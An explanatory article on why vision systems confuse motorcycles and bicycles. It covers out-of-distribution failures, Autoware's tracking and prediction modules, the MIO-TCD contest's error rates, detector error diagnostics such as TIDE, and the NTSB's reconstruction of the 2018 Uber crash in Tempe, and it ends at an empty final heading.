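# Why AI vision systems misidentify vehicles: motorcycle–bicycle confusion and out-of-distribution failures

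## How does a vision system name a vehicle, and what counts as out of distribution?

Vehicle classification means assigning a vehicle in an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bicycle, motorcycle, car or truck. Driver-assistance systems, driverless cars, traffic cameras and military targeting software all classify vehicles, and in each of them other software acts on the result. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, does the classifying. Developers train it by running it on images that people have labelled and adjusting the numbers until its outputs match the labels.

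These networks fail in two ways. They can confuse classes that the training data covered, as when a network labels a motorcycle "bicycle". They can also fail on something unlike the training data, such as a cargo e-bike or a truck lying on its side. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution, or OOD. The two failures overlap more than their names suggest, and tracing how the system handles a single object, from camera to brakes, helps explain why.

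### From the camera to the brakes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of a driverless car into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. A camera does the sensing, producing a grid of pixel values many times a second. Understanding starts with a detector, a model that locates and classifies objects. If a rider on two wheels approaches the car's path from the side, the detector puts a box around the rider and computes a raw score, or logit, for every class on its list.

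Say there are three classes. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

| Class | Logit z | e^z | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 4.1 | 60.34 | 0.85 |
| Motorcycle | 2.3 | 9.97 | 0.14 |
| Car | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 70.68 | 1 (before rounding) |

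The detector outputs "bicycle" with a confidence of 0.85. Because of the exponential, a modest change in a logit can change the confidence a lot, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noted early on in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Adding 1 to the motorcycle logit in the table raises its share from 0.14 to 0.31.

If the rider is replaced by someone on a mobility scooter, none of the three labels fits, but the three values must still sum to 1. At least one of them must therefore be a third or more, and it can easily be much higher. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 5 from each score in the table still gives 0.85 for bicycle, although every raw score is now negative. An object that matches all three classes badly can therefore get a high score for bicycle, and networks have other reasons to be overconfident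 about unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) warns for this reason against reading a softmax value as the chance of being right. Softmax assumes that every object belongs to one of the listed classes, but public roads also contain objects that no fixed list covers.

A single image shows a rider's position but not their speed, so the car needs a tracker to link detections of the same object across frames and estimate its motion. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position from its last estimated position and velocity, then shifts the prediction part of the way towards the new detection. The size of the shift depends on two settings: Q, for how erratically the object is likely to move, and R, for how inaccurate the detections are likely to be. *CANMOT* (2026) gives each class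 its own Q and R because bicycles, motorcycles and cars differ in both. *DINO-CoDT* (2025) varies the equations by class, assuming constant velocity for vehicles and trucks, and constant turn rate and acceleration for pedestrians and bicycles. In either design, a wrong label gives the filter the wrong motion model.

A label can also affect whether the tracker recognises the rider as the same object from one frame to the next. The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of the open-source driving system Autoware, sets its matching limits by class. By default, a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle detection can continue a track from any of those three classes, but not a car's track. Bicycles and motorcycles also share one tracker model. So a rider whose label flips from "bicycle" to "motorcycle" for a frame keeps the same track, while a flip to "car" breaks the link. ROS Index, a catalogue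 of robotics software, lists a package that can run a separate tracker for each class, in which case the flip to "motorcycle" could break the link too. Abrecht and colleagues describe detections that come and go, or swing in confidence, over a short video in which hardly anything changes, and unstable labels played a part in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

The system next predicts where the rider will be over the following seconds. An older build of the Autoware Foundation's *map_based_prediction* requires a label for every object and uses it to choose the prediction rule. It predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the lane on the map, and that motorcycles will travel in a straight line, at least away from crosswalks. For pedestrians and bicycles that stop near a crosswalk or move towards one, it adds a path across the crosswalk. Autoware also has a learned predictor, *autoware simpl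 prediction*, which takes the label as an input and has separate categories for cyclists and motorcyclists.

The classifier's uncertainty tends to be lost at this stage. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that predictors typically take only the most likely class, and gives the example of a bicycle that looks like a motorcycle to show how this can go wrong. The predictor does not receive the 0.14 in the table above.

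The planner then decides whether to brake. In the Autoware Foundation's *Crosswalk* module, a yes-or-no setting for each of four object types (unknown, pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle) determines whether the car will stop for that type. For an object of an enabled type, the module compares how long the car and the object will each take to reach the possible collision point. If one will pass well before the other, the car continues. If the times are close, the module inserts a stop point, preferably one the car can reach with gentle deceleration. An optional setting cancels the stop if it would require braking harder than a set limit. Low-level controllers carry out the planner's decision.

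### How much depends on the label

A crude predictor that has no speed measurement might infer speed from class. If it assumes 20 km/h for a bicycle and 80 km/h for a motorcycle, it predicts that a bicycle will cover about 17 metres in three seconds and a motorcycle about 67. Confusing the two classes therefore shifts the rider's predicted position by about 50 metres. If the rider is 40 metres from the point where the two paths cross, the predictor would place a bicycle well short of that point after three seconds and a motorcycle well past it.

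Real systems can be less crude than this. ROS Index also lists a prediction package that estimates speed from an object's past positions and uses the object's type only to choose what sort of path to generate. *Technically Speaking Predicting the Future*, the driverless-car company Motional's account of its own software, describes a predictor that uses other road users' position, velocity and acceleration. A system that measures speed directly will predict the rider's position roughly correctly over the next second or two, whatever the label.

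The label still matters. An object that has just appeared has no past positions, so any assumption about its typical speed matters most in the first few frames. Typical speeds differ by class. In the urban data of *nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset from the United States and Singapore, moving bicycles average 4 metres per second and moving cars 6.6. Even when a system measures speed, the measurement may not reach the components downstream. By default, Autoware's tracker estimates velocity for objects of unknown class but does not export it to those components.

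Many wrong labels, however, do no harm. Abrecht and colleagues describe an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. They also say that mistaking a bus for a truck is much less dangerous than mistaking a person for road surface. Confusing a bicycle with a motorcycle falls somewhere between the two, and how dangerous it is depends on the software that receives the label. It makes little difference to Autoware's tracker, but it might matter a lot to a predictor with separate rules for bicycles and motorcycles.

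### Four kinds of failure

A distribution, written P(x, y), describes how often each combination of image x and correct label y occurs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P(x, y) is the same as in training, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs. Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every road OOD, since a week of rain is enough to change P(x, y). Identifying what changed is therefore more informative than only labeling the data OOD.

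Some errors are in-distribution, meaning that the network mislabels an image similar to those it was trained on. For example, it may output "bicycle" for a motorcycle seen side-on in good light, even though the training set holds thousands of pictures like it.

Under covariate shift, known classes look different from how they looked in training. P(x), the distribution of images, changes, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Other examples are a motorcycle covered in snow, or one that a traffic camera films from above when all the training images came from dashboard cameras. The truck on its side also fits this category because it is still a truck.

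Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the look of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a distant, blurred silhouette is equally typical of bicycles and motorcycles. In a training city with nine bicycles to every motorcycle, the correct probability of "bicycle" for that silhouette is 0.9, and a well-trained network will output 0.9. In a city with nine motorcycles to every bicycle, the correct probability is 0.1, but the network still outputs 0.9, so its "bicycle" label is wrong nine times out of ten for the same silhouette.

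A novel class is a kind of object for which the system has no label, such as the mobility scooter, so any label the network assigns will be wrong.

Labeling a motorcycle "bicycle" can therefore be an in-distribution error, a case of covariate shift or a case of label shift. It cannot be a novel class, because "motorcycle" is on the system's list of classes. Nobody can tell which it is from the picture alone, without knowing what was in the training data. The causes are often mixed. When camera-based detectors did somewhat worse on the Singapore part of *nuScenes*, the dataset's developers suspected both that objects look different there and that the classes occur in different proportions.

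The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "label shift". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes. Hodge and colleagues define label shift as a change in P(y) but illustrate it with a new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) associates it mainly with the effects of data curation, such as reweighting and mislabelling. Treating a new class as a change in P(y) makes some sense, since the new class's probability rises from zero in training, as the formula in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) makes explicit. But the practical difference is large, because engineers can reweight the network's outputs if motorcycles have become more common, whereas reweighting cannot produce a label that is missing from the network's list.

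### Where the boundary lies

The people who build a dataset choose its list of classes, and these lists differ. *nuScenes* has annotations for 23 classes, which its developers cut to 10 for the detection task by merging similar classes and dropping rare ones. They put wheelchairs and personal mobility devices under "void". *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, counts motorised bikes and mopeds as motorcycles, reserves "bicycle" for human-powered machines and gives electric scooters and similar devices a class of their own. Waymo's labels for its laser-scanner data separate bicycle from bicyclist and motorcycle from motorcyclist. Labelling an e-bike a bicycle is therefore an error under the rules of *Mixed Signals*, but would be correct under rules that classify by whether a vehicle has pedals.

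The intended conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD), also matter. The definition that Abrecht and colleagues take from the Society of Automotive Engineers includes geography, time of day, weather and the kind of road. Hodge and colleagues use the ODD to separate three situations, with traffic signs as their example. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car for the European market. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. And a model may fail to learn some other sign because of how its developers tuned the training. Similarly, a cargo e-bike in a European city is inside the ODD, so the car is meant to handle it, but it may be OOD for the model if the training images included none.

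What counts as out of distribution also changes over time. Electric scooters appeared after many datasets were complete, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector with no scooter class to label scooter riders as pedestrians.

Research on OOD detection, meaning software that flags unfamiliar inputs, mostly uses a narrower convention in which an input is out of distribution only if its class is not on the classifier's list. *COOkeD* (2025) counts an image with covariate shift as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. The snow-covered motorcycle is in-distribution under this convention, but not under the definition in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as separate axes, which seems the clearest approach. A car whose network has no "bicycle"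 class needs a different kind of warning from one that meets familiar traffic at night. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that tests should include known classes with a changed appearance, which earlier research had largely left out.

Near-OOD objects closely resemble a known class, as a cargo e-bike resembles a bicycle. Far-OOD objects, such as a cow in the road, resemble none of the vehicle classes. *COOkeD* explains that near-OOD images differ from the training data only in category, while far-OOD images also differ in general appearance, which makes them easier to tell apart. New vehicles tend to be variations on old ones, so they tend to be near-OOD and harder to tell apart from known classes.

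### Counting the errors

Engineers tabulate a system's answers against the true classes in a confusion matrix to see which classes it mixes up. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class.

| True class | Predicted bicycle | Predicted motorcycle | Predicted car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 180 | 16 | 4 | 200 |
| Motorcycle | 24 | 70 | 6 | 100 |
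| Car | 6 | 4 | 690 | 700 |

The system gets 940 of the 1,000 answers right, or 94%, but it does worse on motorcycles. Recall, the share of a class's true members that the system finds, is 70% for motorcycles (70 of 100). Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, is 78% for motorcycles (70 of the 90 objects that the system called motorcycles). For bicycles, recall is 90% and precision is 86%. A detector can also miss an object altogether, which requires an extra column and lowers recall further.

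Label shift can lower precision even when the network and the look of every vehicle stay the same. Suppose the table had 100 bicycles and 200 motorcycles instead of the reverse, with the same error rates within each row. Bicycle recall would still be 90%, but the system would label 90 bicycles, 48 motorcycles and 6 cars as "bicycle", and precision would fall from 86% to 62.5%.

The table has no row for mobility scooters. Unless the test set has a separate category for such objects, the score doesn't count the system's answers for them, and it stays at 94% no matter how many are on the road.

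## Which vehicles do classifiers confuse, and how often?

One team in a 2017 contest that used traffic-camera images published a complete confusion matrix with motorcycles and bicycles as separate classes. The matrix shows how the team's network classified each of them. The networks in the contest are now old, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

### The MIO-TCD contest

The images came from MIO-TCD, a dataset from the traffic-technology company Miovision. According to Miovision's *Details of the MIO-TCD dataset*, the classification part has 648,959 images in 11 categories, taken by cameras across Canada and the United States, and nearly 200 people helped label the dataset. Each image is a crop around one object, so a network only has to name the object without having to find it. The "background" category is for crops with no road user in them.

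The categories differ greatly in size. Of about 521,000 training images, 49.96% were cars (about 260,000), 30.68% were background, 0.44% were bicycles (about 2,300) and 0.38% were motorcycles (about 2,000).

Miovision's *Results on the classification challenge* lists each network's overall accuracy and its recall for every class. The table shows these figures, in per cent, for six of the networks. The first three are standard designs that the organisers ran for comparison, and the other three are contest entries.

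| Network | Overall accuracy | Car recall | Bicycle recall | Motorcycle recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.17 | 90.6 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| VGG-19 | 95.64 | 96.4 | 75.3 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.68 | 97.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| RXD-CV-CW | 97.67 | 98.2 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| EDeN | 97.80 | 97.9 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| DropCNN | 97.95 | 98.5 | 89.5 | 91.1 |

AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, classified 89% of the images correctly but missed more than three quarters of the motorcycles. Bicycles and motorcycles together made up less than 1% of the images, so a network could mislabel all of them and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy. AlexNet's average recall was only 56% with every class weighted equally, and it recognised none of the non-motorised vehicles.

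The strongest entries did far better, with recalls of roughly 90–94% for motorcycles and 87–92% for bicycles. Even these networks did worse on two-wheelers than on cars, partly because there were few two-wheeler examples to train on. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to the remaining differences between entries. The most accurate entry in the table correctly identified fewer bicycles than RXD-CV-CW.

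### What the network took two-wheelers for

The published confusion matrix belongs to EDeN, short for Ensemble of Deep Networks, which combines the outputs of three networks. These are its rows for bicycles, motorcycles and pedestrians, in per cent of each true class:

| True class | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Pedestrian | Car | Background | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 89.8 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
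| Motorcycle | 1.4 | 93.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1.7 | 0.4 | 93.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

EDeN labelled 1.4% of bicycles "motorcycle" and 1.4% of motorcycles "bicycle". It labelled bicycles "pedestrian" five times as often as "motorcycle". When it misclassified motorcycles, it mostly labelled them as background or cars.

Both 1.4% rates rest on very few misclassified images. The published percentages fit a test set of 571 bicycles and 495 motorcycles, which would mean that EDeN labelled 8 bicycles "motorcycle" and 7 motorcycles "bicycle". With counts this small, chance alone could have put either rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 3%. A few wrong labels in the test set would also change the rates noticeably, and EDeN's developers found images in the MIO-TCD data where the network was right and the human label was wrong.

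EDeN wrongly labeled about 20 images "motorcycle", and 8 of those were bicycles. Bicycles therefore made up a large part of the false motorcycle labels, even though EDeN mistook only a small share of all bicycles for motorcycles.

When the developers looked through the errors of two of their networks, they noticed that the networks persistently confused bicycles with pedestrians, pickup trucks with cars, and non-motorised vehicles with trucks. Motorcycle–bicycle confusion wasn't among the persistent errors they noticed. They attributed the bicycle and non-motorised vehicle errors to images that contain two things. A picture of a bicycle usually has a person in it, and a picture from the non-motorised class often has a truck in it, so the network can correctly recognise something in the image and still give the wrong answer.

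The finished ensemble confused larger vehicles at higher rates than it confused motorcycles and bicycles. It labeled 8.8% of single-unit trucks "articulated truck", 6.8% of work vans "car" and 3.6% of pickups "car". It also labeled 1.9% of cars "pickup", which amounts to many images because cars are so common. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, the ensemble confused cars and pickups in roughly 1,700 images, against 15 for motorcycles and bicycles. Which confusion matters more depends on what the labels are for. For example, someone estimating the traffic on a road would probably worry more about cars and pickups.

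The developers tried to fix the problem of images that showed two things at once with a voting rule. Their test procedure already cut each image into five overlapping patches, one from each corner and one from the centre, and averaged the five predictions. Under the new rule, if the network labelled even one patch "bicycle", the final answer was "bicycle".

With the voting rule, the network's bicycle precision rose from 0.904 to 0.932, while its recall stayed at 0.909. It found 519 of the 571 bicycles both before and after, and its false "bicycle" labels fell from about 55 to 38. It isn't clear why precision improved, since one would expect such a rule to find more bicycles but also add some false labels. The developers credited the rule with solving the problem, but for bicycles the evidence is weak, because the network found no more of them with the rule than without it. The full ensemble,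 which averaged this network with the two others, found 513 bicycles, slightly fewer than the network with the voting rule found alone.

### When the system also has to find the vehicle

The contest's classification task supplied the crops, which made the problem much easier because methods didn't have to locate the vehicles. A second task used full camera frames. *MIO-TCD* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that the best methods reached over 96% accuracy on the crops and a mean average precision of 77% on the frames. Accuracy and mean average precision are different measures, so the difference between these scores isn't a 19-point drop in performance.

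A detector's box rarely matches the true box exactly. The usual measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a motorcycle is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the box is 50 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33. A common rule is to accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5 and its label is correct.

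Average precision (AP) for a class is the average of the precision at each level of recall, with predictions sorted from most to least confident. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the APs over all classes. A detector's mAP can fall because it mislabels a motorcycle, places the box badly or misses the motorcycle entirely, so two detectors with the same mAP can have quite different faults.

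In 2012 Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a way to tell such faults apart. They took a detector's most confident predictions for a class, as many as there were real examples of the class, and sorted the false ones into four groups:

- The detector found an object of the right class but drew a poor box (IoU between 0.1 and 0.5), or reported the same object twice.
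- The box overlapped an object from a similar class. For a motorbike, this meant any other vehicle.
- The box overlapped an object from a dissimilar class, such as a person.
- The box contained only background, or an object that the dataset had no label for.

They applied this to two detectors of the time, using consumer photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. Other vehicles accounted for 37% of one detector's false motorbike detections, and poor bounding boxes accounted for 30%. For the other detector, the figures were 39% and 26%. Bicycles seem to have been the most common of the other vehicles, making up at least a tenth of each detector's false motorbike detections.

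*Mid-level Elements for Object Detection*, by Bansal, Shrivastava and colleagues, applied the same method to its own detector and reported results for motorbikes and bicycles. Of the motorbike detections examined, 56% were correct, 23% were another vehicle, 14% were a dissimilar object and 7% had a poorly fitting bounding box. For bicycles, 65% were correct, 12% were another vehicle and 10% had a poorly fitting box. Other vehicles made up about half of the false motorbike detections but only a third of the false bicycle detections.

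These percentages are much larger than EDeN's 1.4%, but they are shares of a detector's predictions or of its false predictions, whereas 1.4% is a share of all the real bicycles or motorcycles. They also cover every other vehicle class and come from much weaker detectors. If a detector made few false detections overall, 37% of its false motorbike detections could be on other vehicles and it would still mislabel very few bicycles.

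In 2014 Hoiem and colleagues announced that this software had computed some summary plots incorrectly, including the plot of error types for all vehicles combined, so its grouped results need some care. They didn't mention the charts for single classes, such as motorbikes, in the announcement.

Hoiem and colleagues also found that some 30–40% of objects had no detection even at low confidence, and that object size was the best single explanation. On a version of AP adjusted for how common each class is, the two detectors scored 0.14 and 0.20 on the smallest tenth of bicycles, and 0.50 or more on every larger group. Both detectors did slightly better on lightly obscured bicycles than on fully visible ones, presumably because bicycles in photographs so often have something in front of them, such as a rider's leg.

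### Putting a price on each kind of error

Counting errors gives high-confidence and low-confidence mistakes equal weight, although high-confidence mistakes lower AP more. Hoiem and colleagues also counted a box that was both badly placed and wrongly labelled as a class confusion, which inflates that category. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) puts such boxes in a separate category, for six types of error in total. If the true object is a motorcycle, a "bicycle" box with an IoU of 0.8 is a classification error, and the same box with an IoU of 0.3 is an error of both class and location. A "motorcycle" box with an IoU of 0.3 is a localisation error. The other three types are duplicates, detections of background and missed objects.

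To find out how much each type of error matters, their software corrects all the errors of that type, leaves the rest alone and calculates how much AP rises. The table gives the results, in points, for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The columns differ only in how closely a box must fit the object to count as correct.

| | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.7 | IoU of at least 0.9 |
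|---|---|---|---|
| AP before any correction | 61.7 | 49.7 | 12.0 |
| Gain from correcting: wrong class | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Poor box | 6.2 | 18.1 | 55.1 |
| Wrong class and poor box | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Duplicate | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Background | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Missed object | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

At the usual threshold, wrong labels lowered the detector's score about half as much as missed objects did. At the strictest threshold they seem to lower it hardly at all, though the detector and its labels are the same. Many benchmarks average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and Bolya and colleagues point out that this biases the score heavily towards box placement. A developer could make real progress on telling motorcycles from bicycles and see very little change in such a score.

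Correcting each error type separately matters because older software kept each correction in place as it moved to the next, which made the types it corrected late look more serious than they were. Bolya and colleagues showed this by swapping the order of two corrections, which sharply reduced the apparent importance of background errors.

Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, concluded that classification is the largest source of error, but he counted missed objects as classification errors along with confusions between classes. The *TIDE* figures fit that conclusion reasonably well, since misses and wrong labels together lower detectors' scores more than poor boxes do at the 0.5 threshold. Borji also gave a classifier the true boxes, so it only had to name the objects in them. Even then, it correctly named only 94.8%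 of the objects in PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and 86.7% of those in COCO, which has 80.

*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined the internal steps of detectors and found that most of what TIDE calls localisation errors came from the component that scores classes. This can happen when a detector produces a well-placed box but scores it too low and keeps a worse one. The TIDE categories describe the error in the output, not its cause. A developer who responds to a large localisation figure by working on box placement may therefore be repairing the wrong part.

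On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, Bolya and colleagues found that missed objects were a major problem for Mask R-CNN, largely because many of the objects are small. The model almost never mistook background for an object. This suggests that a distant rider might go undetected, and getting better at telling motorcycles from bicycles wouldn't prevent that. But the finding covers all classes together, and TIDE puts all wrong labels in one category regardless of which classes were confused, so it doesn't show how often Mask R-CNN confused motorcycles and bicycles on Cityscapes.

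Some of these errors come from bad annotations rather than the detector. Bolya and colleagues inspected the 100 most confident localisation errors on COCO and found that bad annotations caused 30 of them. For background errors, the figure was 50 out of 100. In many cases the annotators had not marked an object that was there.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds that most confusion is between vehicles that look alike, at least among cars. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a system on 3,805 vehicles. Its classes included passenger car, SUV, pickup and minivan, but no two-wheelers. The system correctly labelled 91% of passenger cars, 97% of SUVs and 92% of pickups. It mislabelled 3.2% of passenger cars as SUVs and 1.3% of SUVs as passenger cars, which the paper attributes to the resemblance between sedans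 and smaller SUVs. The paper describes confusion of pickups as minor because only 12 were labelled "SUV", but that is 5.5% of the 217 pickups, a higher rate than for passenger cars.

The system can also answer "unknown", so its recall reflects withheld labels as well as wrong ones. It withheld a label from 78 passenger cars and mislabeled 54. It was correct on 96% of the passenger cars it did label. A system without the "unknown" option would have had to guess at the other 78.

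How often a system confuses vehicles also depends on how finely its classes divide them. The 2026 system mislabelled 89 passenger cars and SUVs, and 71 of those errors were confusions between the two classes. Merging them into a single "car" class would remove about four fifths of the errors without changing the network. Merging motorcycles and bicycles would help EDeN much less. It mislabelled 89 two-wheelers, but only 15 of those errors were motorcycle–bicycle confusions. The other 74 would remain, including all the bicycles it labelled as pedestrians.

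Detectors can mistake background for a vehicle more often than they mistake one vehicle for another. *YOLO-APD* (2025), which presents a detector designed mainly for pedestrians on difficult roads, reports a high rate of false "vehicle" and "bike" detections where there was only background. These errors are visible because the paper's confusion matrix includes a background column. When a paper gives only mAP, readers can't tell whether a low score for bicycles comes from confusion with motorcycles, pedestrians or background, or from missed detections.

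Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text, are hard to score with AP because it needs a confidence for every box to sort the predictions. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) therefore dropped mAP and counted errors in the six TIDE categories instead. Its figures are for surgical instruments and can't be applied to traffic, but the same method would work for vehicles.

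EDeN's 1.4% also can't be transferred directly to a car's vision system or to another country, because it comes from cropped images, North American traffic cameras and networks designed years ago. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset from traffic cameras in India, has separate classes for bicycles and motorbikes and adds local types such as auto-rickshaws. Even if the error rates stayed the same, label shift would change the precision. In the earlier example of a city with nine motorcycles for every bicycle, a network with exactly EDeN's error rates would be wrong more often when it labels a two-wheeler "bicycle". About 12% of those two-wheelers would be motorcycles, compared with a little over 1% in the 2017 contest.

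## What has happened when a system acted on a wrong reading of a vehicle?

Error rates don't measure the consequences of a wrong label. Evidence about those comes from crashes, recalls, and police and military records, and its quality varies a lot. For one fatal crash, investigators published every label the software assigned in the last six seconds before impact. In some other cases, the manufacturer has admitted that its software wrongly predicted a vehicle's path, or investigators have concluded that the software never detected the vehicle. For several well-known crashes, the published evidence doesn't show what the software detected, so the popular explanation is a guess.

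### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV run as a test car by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was in control, and an operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

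The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicyclist, or as "other" if it couldn't identify the object.

The software predicted where an object would go from a goal and a tracking history, which listed the places where it had already detected the object. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of following that lane. If the label changed, the software stopped using the history and started a new one. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary, and disregarded them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

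Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The table shows how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
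| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The first label came from the radar and all the later ones from the lidar. The system never labeled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she was on a collision course until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The lost history is the best-known part of this sequence, and it clearly did harm. Each time the label changed, the software had to work out her movement from scratch. A person walking at a normal pace moves about 14 centimetres in the tenth of a second between the first "bicycle" label and the next prediction, so the software had very little movement on which to base that prediction.

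But the software also assigned the wrong goals. After that prediction, the label stayed "bicycle" for about a second, long enough for someone walking across a road to cover well over a metre, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. This suggests that a stable wrong label could also have led to a wrong prediction, because the software gave more weight to the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than to what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB cautions that the prediction process took in many more factors than its table shows, so the data aren't enough to determine how much each fault contributed.

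Because of its prediction 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right to go around Herzberg, who was now partly in the car's lane. That plan made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the gap on that side had closed.

It isn't known why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian". The NTSB said only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. A person pushing a bicycle combines two of the classes, and the contest network EDeN had a similar problem with photographs containing both a bicycle and a person, but the comparison is loose because Uber's labels came from radar and lidar. Without knowing how many people pushing bicycles were in Uber's training data, nobody can say whether this was an in-distribution error or a case of covariate shift.

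### Could the software recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

People often say that Uber's software could not recognise pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's report does read that way, giving the absence of a crosswalk as the reason the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Two other passages in the same report contradict this reading. According to the NTSB's analysis, the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. According to the technical description, pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal, but the software might still predict a crossing from their measured velocity, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB's more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the same rule.

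The crosswalk rule was therefore part of the prediction step, not the classifier. If the software had labelled Herzberg a "pedestrian", it would not have assumed that she was following a lane. But it could use her velocity only if the label persisted, so a single correct label among the wrong ones would probably have made little difference.

### Why the car did not brake

The software had detected that a collision was imminent by 1.2 seconds before impact, but it still didn't brake hard. Uber had given it special rules for emergencies, which the company defined as situations that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³).

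In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert them when the delay began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

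A rough calculation shows how restrictive the limits were. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second (43 mph) and was some 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of a little over 8 m/s² (the speed squared divided by twice the distance). That is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s², but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the car could manage on that road. The jerk limit was even more restrictive, because at 5 m/s³ deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the car had left.

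The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It often avoided her without stopping the car, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

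Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. The British organisation Thatcham Research also ran a track test with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds later. Most of the available time had passed while the software mislabelled Herzberg, but prompt, hard braking might still have saved her life.

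### What Uber changed

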